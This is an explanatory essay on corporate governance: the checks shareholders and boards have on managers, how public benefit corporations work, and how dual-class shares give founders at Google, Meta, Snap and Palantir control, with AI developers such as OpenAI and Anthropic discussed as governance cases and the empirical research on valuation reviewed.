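# Founder control, dual-class shares and whether corporate governance can restrain the leaders of AI companies

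## How is a company's leadership meant to be held to account?

Corporate governance is the system of rules and offices that determines who makes a company's decisions and who can replace those decision-makers. In large American companies, the system is mostly designed for many owners, none large enough to control the company alone. But at a number of technology companies, a founder holds most of the votes, often with a much smaller share of the stock, and so picks the directors whose job includes judging the founder. These companies now include several leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Other AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have created unusual governance arrangements of their own.

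Company law in the United States is state law. Delaware law governs OpenAI's commercial company. It also governs Anthropic, as the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows.

### Shareholders, directors and officers

Ostrander Kilns is an invented Delaware company that makes pottery kilns. It has 1,000 shares with one vote each, and a hundred shareholders own ten shares each. It has a board of five directors and a chief executive called Pell.

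The shareholders elect the directors, normally once a year. They also vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter (the founding document filed with the state), and most of these also need the board's agreement. Shareholders do not run the business they own, as the law textbook on Open Casebook notes, so they do not decide what a kiln costs, whether to open a second factory, or whether Pell keeps the job. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts the board, or people working under its direction, in charge of the company's business unless the charter provides otherwise.

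Even a majority shareholder does not have all of the board's powers. In 2015 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, struck down a majority shareholder's attempt to appoint officers directly. Shareholders can amend the bylaws, a company's internal rules, but their power to do so is narrower than the board's, according to *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015).

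If the owners of Ostrander want Pell gone and the board disagrees, they have to replace directors. Holders of 501 shares can remove any or all of the five directors, with or without a reason, and elect others, who can then dismiss Pell. A charter can slow this down by sorting the directors into three classes with staggered three-year terms. Shareholders then need two annual meetings to replace a majority, and they can remove a director early only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise.

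The directors choose the chief executive, approve the main plans and oversee how the officers carry them out. They act as a group, so a lone director who has lost faith in Pell can only try to persuade the others. Three of Ostrander's five directors make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, so three votes are enough to dismiss Pell at a full meeting.

The board of a large company is not expected to run it day to day. According to a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the American Bar Association's committee on corporate laws made this clear in 1974 by rewriting its model statute to refer to management "by or under the direction of" the board.

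The officers are Pell and the other senior managers. They set prices, hire staff and sign contracts. They also write most of the papers that the directors read before a meeting, which matters a great deal because a board can hardly object to something it has not heard about. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports that turn out to be wrong.

### Four checks on a manager

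Pell spends other people's money. Suppose Pell has Ostrander buy a $200,000 aeroplane that it does not need. Each shareholder owns 1 percent of the company and so loses $2,000. Finding out what happened and organising the others might cost $10,000. A shareholder who did this would bear the whole cost but receive only 1 percent of the benefit, so each has good reason to leave it to somebody else. This is the standard conflict of interest between managers and dispersed owners, and company law has four ordinary remedies for it.

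Shareholders can vote against the directors who allowed the purchase. This works only if people who do not answer to Pell hold enough votes and another candidate is running. Under Delaware's default rule, the candidate with the most votes wins, so an unopposed director can win with a single vote.

Shareholders can also sell their shares. One sale has no effect on Pell, but many sales push the price down until an outsider can buy a majority cheaply, replace the board and profit from running the company better. The prospect of such a bid can discipline a board long before a bidder appears. This works only if the shares are traded and a buyer can acquire enough votes to take control.

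The threat of a takeover also pushes companies towards profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, sets out an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. A bidder offers a good price for a company because it plans to drop some costly social commitment. Each small shareholder knows that one decision to sell will barely affect the outcome, so even those who care about the commitment sell. Boards that want to stay in place expect this and drop the commitment themselves. On this account, the threat of shareholders selling pushes boards to cut expensive safety precautions in much the same way as it pushes them to cut wasteful spending on an aeroplane.

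Lawsuits are the remedy with the most extensive body of law. Directors and officers owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for them with care and loyalty. Care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and loyalty requires them to put the company's interests above their own and not break the law to make a profit. A breach usually harms the company, but its board may be reluctant to sue its own members or their friends. A shareholder can then bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf in which any money recovered goes to the company. Delaware sets no minimum shareholding for an ordinary derivative suit, according to Open Casebook, so the owner of a single Ostrander share could bring one.

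Suits against directors are hard to win. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and they acted with due care and in good faith. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* calls the rule the centrepiece of the state's corporate law. Directors breach the duty of care only if they are grossly negligent, and a charter can excuse them from paying damages even then. If the board looked at some figures and honestly thought Ostrander needed an aeroplane, the suit fails. To win, a plaintiff needs a breach that a court is willing to review and enough evidence to show it.

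The remaining check, dismissal by the board, is the quickest of the four and the only one that removes the chief executive directly. It also demands the most of the people involved. Directors have to know what is going on and be willing to act against someone they work with and may owe their seats to, and their decision has to survive the immediate reaction of staff, investors and customers.

### When one owner controls the company

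Suppose someone called Quist buys 600 of Ostrander's shares and becomes chief executive. The old problem shrinks, because Quist bears 60 percent of the loss from any waste and so has a strong reason to watch for it. But a new conflict arises between Quist, who now controls the company, and the minority owners.

Suppose Quist, who holds 600 of Ostrander's 1,000 shares, owns a warehouse and has Ostrander rent it for $100,000 a year more than it is worth. Quist collects the extra $100,000 as landlord but bears $60,000 of the cost as a shareholder, for a net gain of $40,000 at the expense of the holders of the other 400 shares. The gain is larger when the controller's stake is smaller. If special shares gave Quist 60 percent of the votes with only 10 percent of the stock, the gain would be $90,000.

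Three of the checks are now much weaker. The minority cannot outvote Quist, no bidder can buy control unless Quist chooses to sell, and a director who tries to dismiss Quist can expect to lose their seat. Stock exchanges also let a listed company skip some of the requirements for independent directors if it is a "controlled company", meaning that one holder or group has over half the votes for directors.

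That makes the courts more important. When a controller stands on both sides of a deal, Delaware judges have traditionally applied entire fairness, the strictest form of review, which requires the defendants to prove that both the process and the price were fair. Since 2025, the amended Delaware Code has let most such deals avoid that review if disinterested directors or disinterested shareholders approve them.

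Entire fairness, even at its strictest, applies only to conflicted deals, such as the warehouse. Suppose instead that Quist, with no side interest, stakes the company on a new kiln that might burn down its customers' studios. If the board is informed and honest, courts would treat that as a business judgment. The law deals much better with a controller who takes from the company than with one who is reckless with it. In either case, the people in the studios cannot sue under these duties because they are not shareholders.

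### Companies with a public purpose

One way to address that gap is to include the outsiders' interests in the company's purpose. The law requires directors of an ordinary corporation to run it in the shareholders' interests. *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation* (Yosifon, 2026) describes this rule as well established, though some legal scholars dispute how far it goes. In practice, directors have wide latitude because they can nearly always argue that treating workers or neighbours well benefits shareholders in the long run.

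A public benefit corporation turns that latitude into a duty. It is still a for-profit company with shareholders, but its charter must name a public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations.

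The statute sets no rule for how directors should balance the three considerations. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that directors could weigh them equally, or give profit 20 percent and the others 40 percent each, and that Delaware's courts have offered no guidance either. Presumably a board could also give profit most of the weight.

Enforcement is weak, and the wrong people have the power to enforce if the aim is to protect the public. The intended beneficiaries cannot sue, because the public benefit does not create a duty for directors to them. Only shareholders can sue, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares, a requirement that does not apply to ordinary derivative suits. In a private company worth $10 billion, that means about $200 million of stock. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold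 is 2 percent or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, so going public would make a suit against that company far easier to bring.

Public benefit corporation status does not make a shareholder suit against directors easier to win. When directors balance profit against the public purpose, their decision stands if they were informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Fried and Reiter call this a very low bar. They add that shareholders have little reason to sue if the charter has the usual clause excusing directors from damages, as OpenAI's does, because directors without a personal conflict would owe no money even if they lost. Fried and Reiter worry mainly about investors whose profits a board might sacrifice. But the same deference would protect a board that quietly neglected the public purpose, and the shareholders who could object stand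 to gain from that neglect.

A public benefit corporation's other obligations are light. It must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. A state attorney general can go to court to hold a charitable nonprofit's directors to its purpose, but by default no public official has that role at a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California did obtain a continuing role at OpenAI, because a nonprofit controls it.

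A company can write stronger terms into its charter. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, looked for such terms at the nineteen public benefit corporations that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies formed to make acquisitions. None had made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit purpose, and only four required more than a simple majority to give up public benefit status. Thirteen of the other fifteen used supermajority rules to protect other parts of their charters, so their lawyers plainly knew how to write them.

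Dammann is more forgiving, finding that sixteen of the nineteen companies used at least one device that signals commitment and arguing that legislators should wait because the form was still young. That count seems generous, since it includes certification by the nonprofit B Lab and share classes with unequal votes. Certification covers what a company has already done, and unequal votes, as Dammann concedes, protect the purpose only while the founders who hold them still believe in it. In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2020) had reached a similar view from the structure of the statute, arguing that apart from the stated purpose, the form leaves control with shareholders much as before.

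### Why this matters for AI

A few companies make the strongest AI models. The people who control those companies decide which models to train, which to release and which to keep for internal use. Company law treats these as ordinary business decisions, like a manufacturer's choice of a new kiln. A company can release a model without a shareholder vote. If a shareholder complained about the release in court, the court would generally ask whether the directors were informed and free of conflicts, and would leave it to the directors to judge whether the model was safe.

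Special terms can give the decision to another body. At OpenAI, for instance, a safety committee of the controlling nonprofit has the authority to halt a release, as Fried and Reiter describe. Financial pressure works against such terms. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicted that the new pressure for profits after Anthropic's stock market listing would test its commitment to humanity's benefit.

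Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were two of the OpenAI directors who voted in 2023 to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. In a 2024 article that Time quoted, they praised the industry's efforts to govern itself but concluded that without outside oversight those efforts would "end up unenforceable".

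## How does a founder with a small stake hold most of the votes?

Suppose that Ostrander Kilns, the invented company with 1,000 shares, gives its founder 130 shares that carry ten votes each, while the other 870 shares carry one vote each. The founder owns only 13 percent of the stock but has 1,300 of the 2,170 votes, or 59.9 percent. Every share still earns the same dividend. A structure in which some shares carry more votes than others is called dual-class stock, even if the company has three or more classes. The founder's ten-vote shares are called supervoting shares.

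### The arithmetic of control

Let *e* be the founder's economic stake, the fraction of the company's value that the founder owns. If all of it is in ten-vote shares and everyone else has one-vote shares, the founder's fraction of the votes is

10*e* / (10*e* + 1 − *e*) = 10*e* / (1 + 9*e*)

This equals one half when *e* is 1/11, so any stake above 9.1 percent gives the founder a majority. The first few percent of equity add the most votes. A 5 percent stake yields 34 percent of the votes, 10 percent yields 53 percent, and 20 percent yields 71 percent.

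In dual-class companies, founder shares usually carry ten votes each and ordinary shares carry one, according to Renaissance Capital, a firm that researches stock offerings. If each founder share carries *k* votes, the founder needs more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the stock to hold most of the votes, which is about 9 percent at ten votes a share. The software companies C3.ai and Expensify gave certain insiders fifty votes a share, which lowers the threshold to about 2 percent. The energy company TerraForm Global used a hundred votes a share, which lowers it to about 1 percent.

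Non-voting shares also reduce the stake a founder needs for a majority of the votes. If a fraction *n* of the stock is non-voting and outsiders own all of it, a founder with ten-vote shares needs just over (1 − *n*)/11 of the company. When half the stock has no vote, that is just over 4.5 percent.

### Google's ten-vote shares

Google made this structure prominent in the technology industry when it listed on the stock market in 2004. It sold the public Class A shares with one vote each, while many existing holders kept Class B shares with ten votes each. Larry Page, who founded the company with Sergey Brin, argued in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter* that outside pressure tempts companies to give up long-term opportunities to meet quarterly forecasts. He also wanted to make Google harder to take over. As precedents, he cited three newspaper companies with two classes of stock, the New York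 Times, the Washington Post and Dow Jones, along with Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway. Page acknowledged that new investors would share fully in Google's profits but have little influence over its strategy.

After Google's public offering, Page, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had 37.6 percent of the votes. Senior managers and directors as a group, including these three, had 61.4 percent. Page expected the founders' control to grow as shares changed hands, because a ten-vote share generally becomes a one-vote share when it is sold.

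Suppose Ostrander's founder has 100 ten-vote shares, early investors have another 300, and the public has 600 one-vote shares. The founder has 1,000 of 4,600 votes, or 22 percent. The early investors then sell all their shares on the stock market, which converts them to one-vote shares and cuts their votes from 3,000 to 300. Conversion increases the voting power of insiders who keep their shares, so the founder now has 1,000 of 1,900 votes, or 53 percent, without having bought any shares.

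By April 2012, Page, Brin and Schmidt together held a majority of the votes at Google, even though Page and Brin were halfway through a programme of selling some of their stock.

### The non-voting shares and the lawsuit

Even with conversion, each new one-vote share the company issues dilutes the founder's fraction of the votes. Technology companies pay their staff partly in new shares and often use shares to buy other companies. If Ostrander's founder has 53 percent of the votes through 100 ten-vote shares and the company issues another 100 ordinary shares to employees, the founder's fraction falls to exactly half.

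Page and Brin wrote in Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*, published in April 2012, that issuing voting shares to pay staff and buy companies threatened their control. They announced a plan to give every shareholder one new Class C share, with no vote, for each share they already had. Google would then use Class C shares to pay staff and buy companies. The plan needed a majority of the votes, and Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, wrote that it would probably pass because Page, Brin and Schmidt had that majority and supported it.

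The distribution itself did not change anyone's share of the ownership or the votes. After such a distribution, an Ostrander founder with 100 of 1,000 shares would have 200 of 2,000, half of them non-voting, and would still hold a 10 percent stake and 53 percent of the votes. But Ostrander could then issue 1,000 more non-voting shares to its staff, which would cut the founder's stake to 6.7 percent but leave the founder's share of the votes at 53 percent. The founder could also sell 100 non-voting shares for cash without losing any votes.

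Google's founders gave up most of the second advantage. They signed an agreement with a "stapling" clause, which required any of the three who sold a Class C share to also sell a Class B share or convert one to Class A. The clause lapses if their holdings fall below set thresholds. It doesn't affect the first advantage, because the founders sell nothing when the company issues new stock.

Shareholders sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery and settled in June 2013, just before a trial that, according to Liedtke (2013), threatened to show Google in an unflattering light. Under the settlement of *In Re Google Inc. Class C Shareholder Litigation*, the board can waive the stapling agreement only by unanimous vote, after advice from an independent committee and 30 days' public notice. Google also agreed not to oppose a court's use of the strict entire fairness standard to judge such a waiver.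 If Page and Brin's combined share of the votes falls below 15 percent and the board decides in good faith that non-voting shares no longer serve the company, the board must take steps to turn Class C into voting stock.

The settlement also required Google to compensate holders of the non-voting Class C shares if those shares traded at least 1 percent below Class A shares, on average, over the first year. For a gap of 1 to 2 percent, Google would pay a fifth of the difference. The fraction rose in steps until Google owed the whole difference, up to a maximum of 5 percent of the price. The court approved the deal in October 2013, according to Compass Lexecon (2013), a consultancy whose president had given expert evidence that the economics did not support the shareholders' claims. Class C shares began trading in April 2014.

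A year later Google owed Class C holders $522 million, according to a business-law textbook from eCampusOntario. Google paid in stock, giving holders 0.0027455 of a Class C share for each one they held, according to a notice from the clearing house DTCC (2015). This payment covered a fifth of the price gap between Class A and Class C shares, so the average gap must have been roughly 1.4 percent. CBS News (2015) reported that a 5 percent gap would have cost Google $7.5 billion.

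So investors valued a Google vote at very little, which makes sense when three people can already outvote everyone else. Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist at the University of Delaware, suggested that shareholders who took the money might be "penny wise, pound foolish". He has a point about the long run, because without Class C, years of paying employees in voting stock might have returned a majority of the votes to outside shareholders. The settlement compensated shareholders for the market price of a vote in 2014 and 2015, when that prospect was remote.

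### Facebook's borrowed votes

When Facebook listed in 2012, Mark Zuckerberg owned 28.2 percent of its shares. Under the formula above, which assumes that nobody else has supervoting shares, that stake would have carried nearly 80 percent of the votes. It carried less because many employees and early investors also had ten-vote shares.

Zuckerberg added to his own votes through proxies, which are authorisations to vote someone else's shares. Several large holders had given him irrevocable proxies, including his early colleagues Dustin Moskovitz and Sean Parker and the investment firms DST and Greylock, as TechCentral reported. These brought his share of the votes to 56.9 percent.

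Zuckerberg no longer needs the voting proxies that secured his control at the start, because the other early holders have sold or converted almost all of their ten-vote shares. The proxy statement of Facebook's parent, Meta (2026), attributes 99.8 percent of the remaining ten-vote shares to him. His economic stake has fallen by about half since the listing, to 13.5 percent, but his share of the votes has risen to 60.8 percent.

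Little of this stock is in Zuckerberg's own name. One trust and a series of private companies own the ten-vote shares, and he decides how to vote them all. The conversion rule generally makes an exception for transfers of this kind, so a founder can move supervoting shares for estate planning and keep the extra votes. Zuckerberg also votes 639,347 ordinary Meta shares that belong to Biohub, a research organisation. That is a trivial number at Meta, but the separation between votes and money is complete, because he has no financial interest in those shares.

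Under the terms of the 2012 listing, Zuckerberg could choose a successor to take over his control when he died. The argument for trusting a particular founder's judgement does not obviously apply to a successor.

### Snap and Palantir

Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, sold the public only non-voting stock in its 2017 initial offering. Renaissance Capital calls this step unprecedented, and it drew heavy criticism. Google, by contrast, had added non-voting shares years after its listing, and its public investors could still buy Class A shares, which carry votes. Snap's two founders, Evan Spiegel and Bobby Murphy, kept ten-vote shares and nearly 90 percent of the votes. Selling more non-voting shares cannot dilute their voting power, because it adds no votes to the total. Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook's shareholders approved a non-voting class that year, but the company,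 now Meta, still has only its two voting classes.

When Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, listed in 2020, its founders, Alex Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel, held a special class of shares, Class F, with a variable number of votes. That number adjusts to bring the founders' combined votes up to 49.999999 percent of the total, as long as the three together keep a minimum number of shares, originally 100 million. Some of the founders' shares are excluded from this calculation, and their votes can take the founders' total above half.

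Suppose that Palantir's other shareholders have 1,000 votes and the founders' ordinary shares carry 200. Class F then supplies just under 800 votes. If the company issues new shares to staff carrying 500 votes in total, Class F rises to just under 1,300. If the founders instead sell shares carrying 100 votes in total, Class F rises to just under 1,000. Neither dilution nor the founders' sales reduce their voting power until their holdings reach the minimum. Anthropic has since created its own Class F share, on different terms.

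### How secure are Zuckerberg, Page and Brin?

Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015, kept the three classes. The latest figures for the two companies, from April 2026, are as follows.

| Founder | Ten-vote shares | Economic stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 341.8 million | 13.5% | 60.8% |
| Larry Page (Alphabet) | 389.1 million | at least 3.2%, probably about 6.4% | 27.4% |
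| Sergey Brin (Alphabet) | 358.9 million | about 5.9% | 25.3% |

The voting figures come from the companies' proxy statements. The economic stakes need some calculation because Alphabet's proxy statement (2026) leaves out the non-voting Class C shares. Alphabet's *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026) shows that Brin had about 360 million of these in February, almost exactly one for each of his ten-vote shares. Page's 3.2 percent counts only his ten-vote shares, and the higher figure assumes that he has also kept one Class C share for each of them.

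At the April share count, Zuckerberg could sell about 110 million shares, nearly a third of his holding, before losing his majority of the votes. Page and Brin together hold 52.7 percent of the votes and would lose their majority after selling about 71 million ten-vote shares, less than a tenth of what they own. Neither has a majority alone, and if Brin sold everything, Page would have a strong position but not control, with about 36 percent of the votes.

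Alphabet acknowledges in its annual report that its payments in Class C stock help to preserve this narrow lead. Its share buybacks can also widen the lead, since retiring Class A shares, which carry one vote each, raises the founders' fraction of the votes. In the last quarter of 2025 the company bought back 19 million Class C shares but only 1 million Class A shares, so the effect on votes was slight.

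Neither company's supervoting shares expire on a set date. A sunset clause would end the extra votes after a fixed time or event. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* contains a similar proposal from some Alphabet shareholders, which would have the board move to one vote per share within about seven years. Without such a clause, the founders keep control until they sell enough stock or choose to give it up.

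### How common is it?

Dual-class stock used to be rare among technology companies. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts American companies' first sales of shares to the public, excluding banks, very small offerings and some other categories. From 1980 through 2004, the year Google went public, 5 percent of technology offerings had more than one class of stock. The figure was 10 percent from 2005 to 2014 and 41 percent from 2015 to 2025.

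In 2025, 15 of 31 technology offerings were dual-class. Across all industries, 37 of 90 were, or 41 percent, compared with 10 percent from 1980 to 2024. One year with 90 offerings is a small sample, but the rise among technology companies has lasted for more than a decade.

These counts include companies controlled by a family, a parent company or an investment fund. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021) finds that dual-class companies controlled by founders made up 18 percent of all offerings from 2017 to 2019. Ritter's figure for all dual-class companies in those years is 24 percent. The two samples may differ, but founders probably controlled most of the dual-class companies.

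The paper that reported the 18 percent figure suggests that founders win more control when investment capital is plentiful, because investors then have to compete to buy in. Renaissance Capital also thinks investors accept dual-class shares more readily in a boom. Ritter's data fit this only partly. The dual-class fraction reached 33 percent in 2021, when 311 companies listed, and fell to 21 percent in the slump of 2022. But it was higher in 2025 than in 2021, even though fewer than a third as many companies listed. The bargaining explanation could still be right, because the number of listings is a poor guide to how much private money founders can raise.

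## Does founder control make companies better or worse?

When investors compete to buy into a company, its founders could demand a higher price for their shares. Many ask for control instead, and scholars disagree about why. Control may let a founder carry out good plans that outsiders would stop, which would benefit every shareholder. It may also let a founder stay in the job too long or favour pet projects, while the other owners bear most of the cost.

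### The case for secure control

Goshen and Hamdani, in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, argue that founders want control to pursue a strategy they sincerely believe will beat the market, even though outsiders cannot check their reasons. When results are poor, investors can't tell whether the founder is incompetent or unlucky, so they want the power to dismiss the founder or close the business. The founder wants to stop them from doing either before the strategy is complete. If the strategy works, all shareholders profit in proportion to their holdings.

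Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first car company and shut it down after he insisted on perfecting the design before starting production. At his second, investors replaced him with Henry Leland, who renamed the company Cadillac and built the car that Ford had designed. Ford kept control of his third, the Ford Motor Company. Cadillac succeeded too, as they acknowledge, so the example shows why founders value control but doesn't prove that investors are wrong to withhold it.

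Founders often argue that they need control because valuable projects take time. When Larry Page and Sergey Brin proposed Google's non-voting shares in 2012, they wrote that the company had taken more than three years to ship its first Android phone and that the operating system had needed another three to reach critical mass. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) describes a model of this concern by Chemmanur and Jiao (2012), in which a founder chooses between a project that shows results quickly and a more valuable one that looks bad at first. With one vote per share, the founder can lose control if early results disappoint, and so may pick the quick project. Supervoting shares remove that danger, but they also let an untalented founder make little effort without losing control.

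Elon Musk has made a blunter version of the argument. Tesla has only one class of stock, and on a 2025 earnings call he said he did not feel comfortable "building a robot army here" if he could then lose his job because of proxy advisers, the firms that advise investors how to vote.

Even Goshen and Hamdani say that dual-class stock imposes high costs on investors, though it also gives founders a lot of freedom. They argue that a founder who controls a company by owning most of its stock is just as free to pursue a vision but has far more money at risk.

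### The case against permanent control

Bebchuk and Kastiel, in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), object mainly to control that never ends. They accept that founder control may be worth having when a company goes public, but argue that the founder's special insight matters less once the plan has succeeded or the market has changed. The founder also usually sells stock over time, and so bears less of the loss from bad decisions. In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), they argue that the costs of such control rise as the controller's stake shrinks.

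Suppose that Ostrander Kilns has become a large listed company whose founder holds most of the votes. The founder values staying in charge at $20 million, counting the salary, the status and the pleasure of the work. A better manager would raise the company's value by an amount *G*. A founder with an economic stake *e* gains *eG* by stepping aside, and so does it willingly only if

*G* > $20 million / *e*

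A founder with half the stock steps aside for any improvement worth more than $40 million. The improvement has to exceed $200 million if the founder holds 10 percent, and $400 million if the founder holds 5 percent. A fall in the stake from 50 to 40 percent raises the threshold by only $10 million, while a fall from 10 to 5 percent raises it by $200 million. The same calculation explains why a founder might keep supervoting shares even when giving them up would raise the share price.

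At a very large company, though, even a small stake is worth a lot of money. A decision that wiped $100 billion off Meta's market value would cost Mark Zuckerberg, who owns 13.5 percent of the stock, $13.5 billion. That gives him a strong reason to be careful, unless control is also worth billions to him. A large stake also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, because a founder who is certain that a bad project is good will pursue it regardless of how much stock they own. Secure control then protects the founder, whether they are right or wrong.

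Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, put both sides of the argument into one model. A founder decides at the start how hard to work on something useful only to this company. Later the founder diverts a growing fraction of the cash to private ends, such as enjoyable projects that lose money. In year *t* that fraction is

*b*(*t*) = φ(1 − exp(−τ*t*))

where φ is the limit that the fraction approaches and τ sets the speed. If φ is 20 percent and τ is 0.1, the founder takes about 2 percent of the cash in the first year and 13 percent in the tenth. Under one vote per share, shareholders can dismiss the founder as soon as the hard work is done. A founder who expects this works less in the first place. Dual-class stock removes the threat, so the founder works harder, but nobody can stop the diversion. The model therefore predicts that dual-class companies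 are worth more than similar companies when young and less when old.

### When votes and ownership diverge

Most studies measure a company's value with Tobin's q, its market value divided by the accounting value of its assets. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, compiled a comprehensive list of American dual-class companies, with data from 1995 to 2002. Officers and directors held on average about 60 percent of the votes and 40 percent of the stock. Companies had a higher q where these insiders owned more of the stock, and a lower q where they had more of the votes.

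These patterns might reflect the kind of company that adopts dual-class stock. Gompers and colleagues tried to rule this out with instruments, which are facts that help predict whether a company has dual-class stock but should not otherwise affect its value. One was whether the company had a person's name. With this correction, value's link with insiders' votes nearly disappeared, but its link with insiders' ownership mostly remained. Adams and Ferreira doubt the correction because companies with a person's name often have a founder or family involved, which can affect value directly.

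In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) looked for ways that shareholders lose money. They divided insiders' percentage of the votes by their percentage of the stock. This ratio averaged 2.2 among the 503 dual-class companies in their largest sample, which covered 1995 to 2003. They estimated what happens when the ratio rises by one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies (about 2 in the samples for cash and pay, and 1.5 in the sample for acquisitions).

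| Outcome | Sample | Change when the ratio rises |
|---|---|---|
| Value to shareholders of an extra dollar of company cash | 503 companies | 8 cents lower |
| Chief executive's annual pay | 150 companies | $1.05 million higher |
| Stock return over the five days around an acquisition's announcement | 410 acquisitions by 189 companies | 1.04 percentage points lower |

The pay difference is large relative to the average chief executive's pay in the sample, which was $3.5 million. The result for cash is statistically weak. The average acquisition still raised the buyer's share price by 1.4 percent, but companies with high ratios were less likely to withdraw from deals that investors disliked. Among the quarter of acquisitions that investors received worst, the predicted withdrawal rate was 9.3 percent for companies with the lowest ratios and 0.6 percent for those with the highest.

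Zuckerberg's ratio at Meta is 4.5, well above the average in that sample. But the ratio rises when insiders hold more votes and also when they own less stock, so Adams and Ferreira point out that small stakes, rather than extra votes, might explain the results. This fits Gompers and colleagues' finding that ownership had the more robust link with value. It would also make ordinary companies compare less favorably with founder-controlled ones, because a hired chief executive typically owns even less of the company than a founder does.

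### How the effect changes with age

In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022) tested whether founder control gets worse with time. From companies that listed between 1980 and 2019, they paired 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies in the same industry. The companies in each pair had listed within two years of each other and had broadly similar assets and, as far as possible, similar profitability.

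At the end of the year they listed, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20, 14 percent higher than the 2.81 average of the companies matched with them. After further statistical controls, the premium was 0.32 points of q, and from the ninth year there was a discount of 0.23 points. The premium became a discount after seven years in the main analysis and after nine in some of the alternative tests. The early premium was clearest for companies run by founders aged 49 or under, at about 0.57 points over the first six years. Only about a fifth of the dual-class companies moved to a single class within a decade.

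The result depends heavily on how the companies are compared. When Cremers and colleagues averaged all 8,277 companies without matching them, dual-class companies had lower valuations than single-class companies from the start. Dual-class companies tend to be older and larger when they list and to work in different industries, which can hide an early premium.

Kim and colleagues followed companies that changed their share structure, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the structure from the quality of the company. Their data include about 230 companies that switched to dual-class stock after listing and about 350 that gave it up between 1971 and 2022. They compared each company's change in value with the change at companies that kept their structure. Value, measured by Tobin's q, rose by 0.21 points in the year of a switch to dual-class stock and mostly stayed higher for five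 years, but the gain was gone after ten. Patents rose and stayed higher. When companies gave up dual-class stock, value fell at first and then recovered, while patents fell and stayed lower.

Investors also reacted more favorably when young companies announced a switch to dual-class stock. Shares in companies no more than 12 years old rose by 2.9 percent on average, after allowing for market movements. The reaction was 3.5 percentage points lower for older companies.

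This is better evidence than comparing different companies at one moment. Switching and non-switching companies had followed similar paths beforehand, and the effects were concentrated in industries where investments are hard to use elsewhere, as the model predicts. But companies still chose when to switch. Since 1994, American exchanges have also barred listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' votes, so many of the switches to dual-class stock probably predate today's technology companies. An earlier version of the research, by Kim and Michaely, reported that dual-class companies became less innovative as they aged, so the patent result is less settled than the value result.

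Age may matter to the case for sunset clauses. Robert Jackson, a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, argued in 2018 for these time limits on extra votes. Kim and colleagues found that giving up dual-class stock lowered a company's value only if it had no sunset clause. Sunset clauses may therefore have a drawback, because founders who expect to lose control may put in less effort from the beginning.

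Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934, a rare case of a government taking the choice away from companies. Adams and Ferreira report that Moortgat and colleagues (2025) found that investors reacted slightly negatively to the change at companies that had used the structure since their founding, and positively at companies that had adopted it later. Because the same law affected all the companies at once, they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

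### Selection and stock returns

Founders of promising companies can more easily demand control, so dual-class companies can be worth more on average even if founder control has no effect on value. Suppose that 50 companies are worth $4 billion each and another 50 are worth $2 billion each, whatever their voting rules. Investors accept dual-class stock at 30 of the more valuable companies and 10 of the others. The dual-class companies are then worth $3.5 billion on average and the rest $2.67 billion, a premium of 31 percent. If the stronger companies' advantage fades over time, the premium fades too, and founder control appears to become worse for companies as they age.

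Cremers and colleagues accept that selection could explain much of the early premium they found. If luck contributed to that premium, its fading would not be enough to turn the premium into a discount, but companies leaving the stock market might help explain the change. Fewer than half of the founder-run companies in their sample were still listed after eight years. If the best single-class companies stay independent while the best dual-class companies sell themselves, or the reverse, comparing the survivors is no longer fair.

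Stock returns have similar problems and measure something different. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that, in Jay Ritter's data, dual-class technology offerings since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while single-class technology offerings trailed by 2.4 points. A gap this large is hard to reconcile with the claim that founders routinely ruin their investors.

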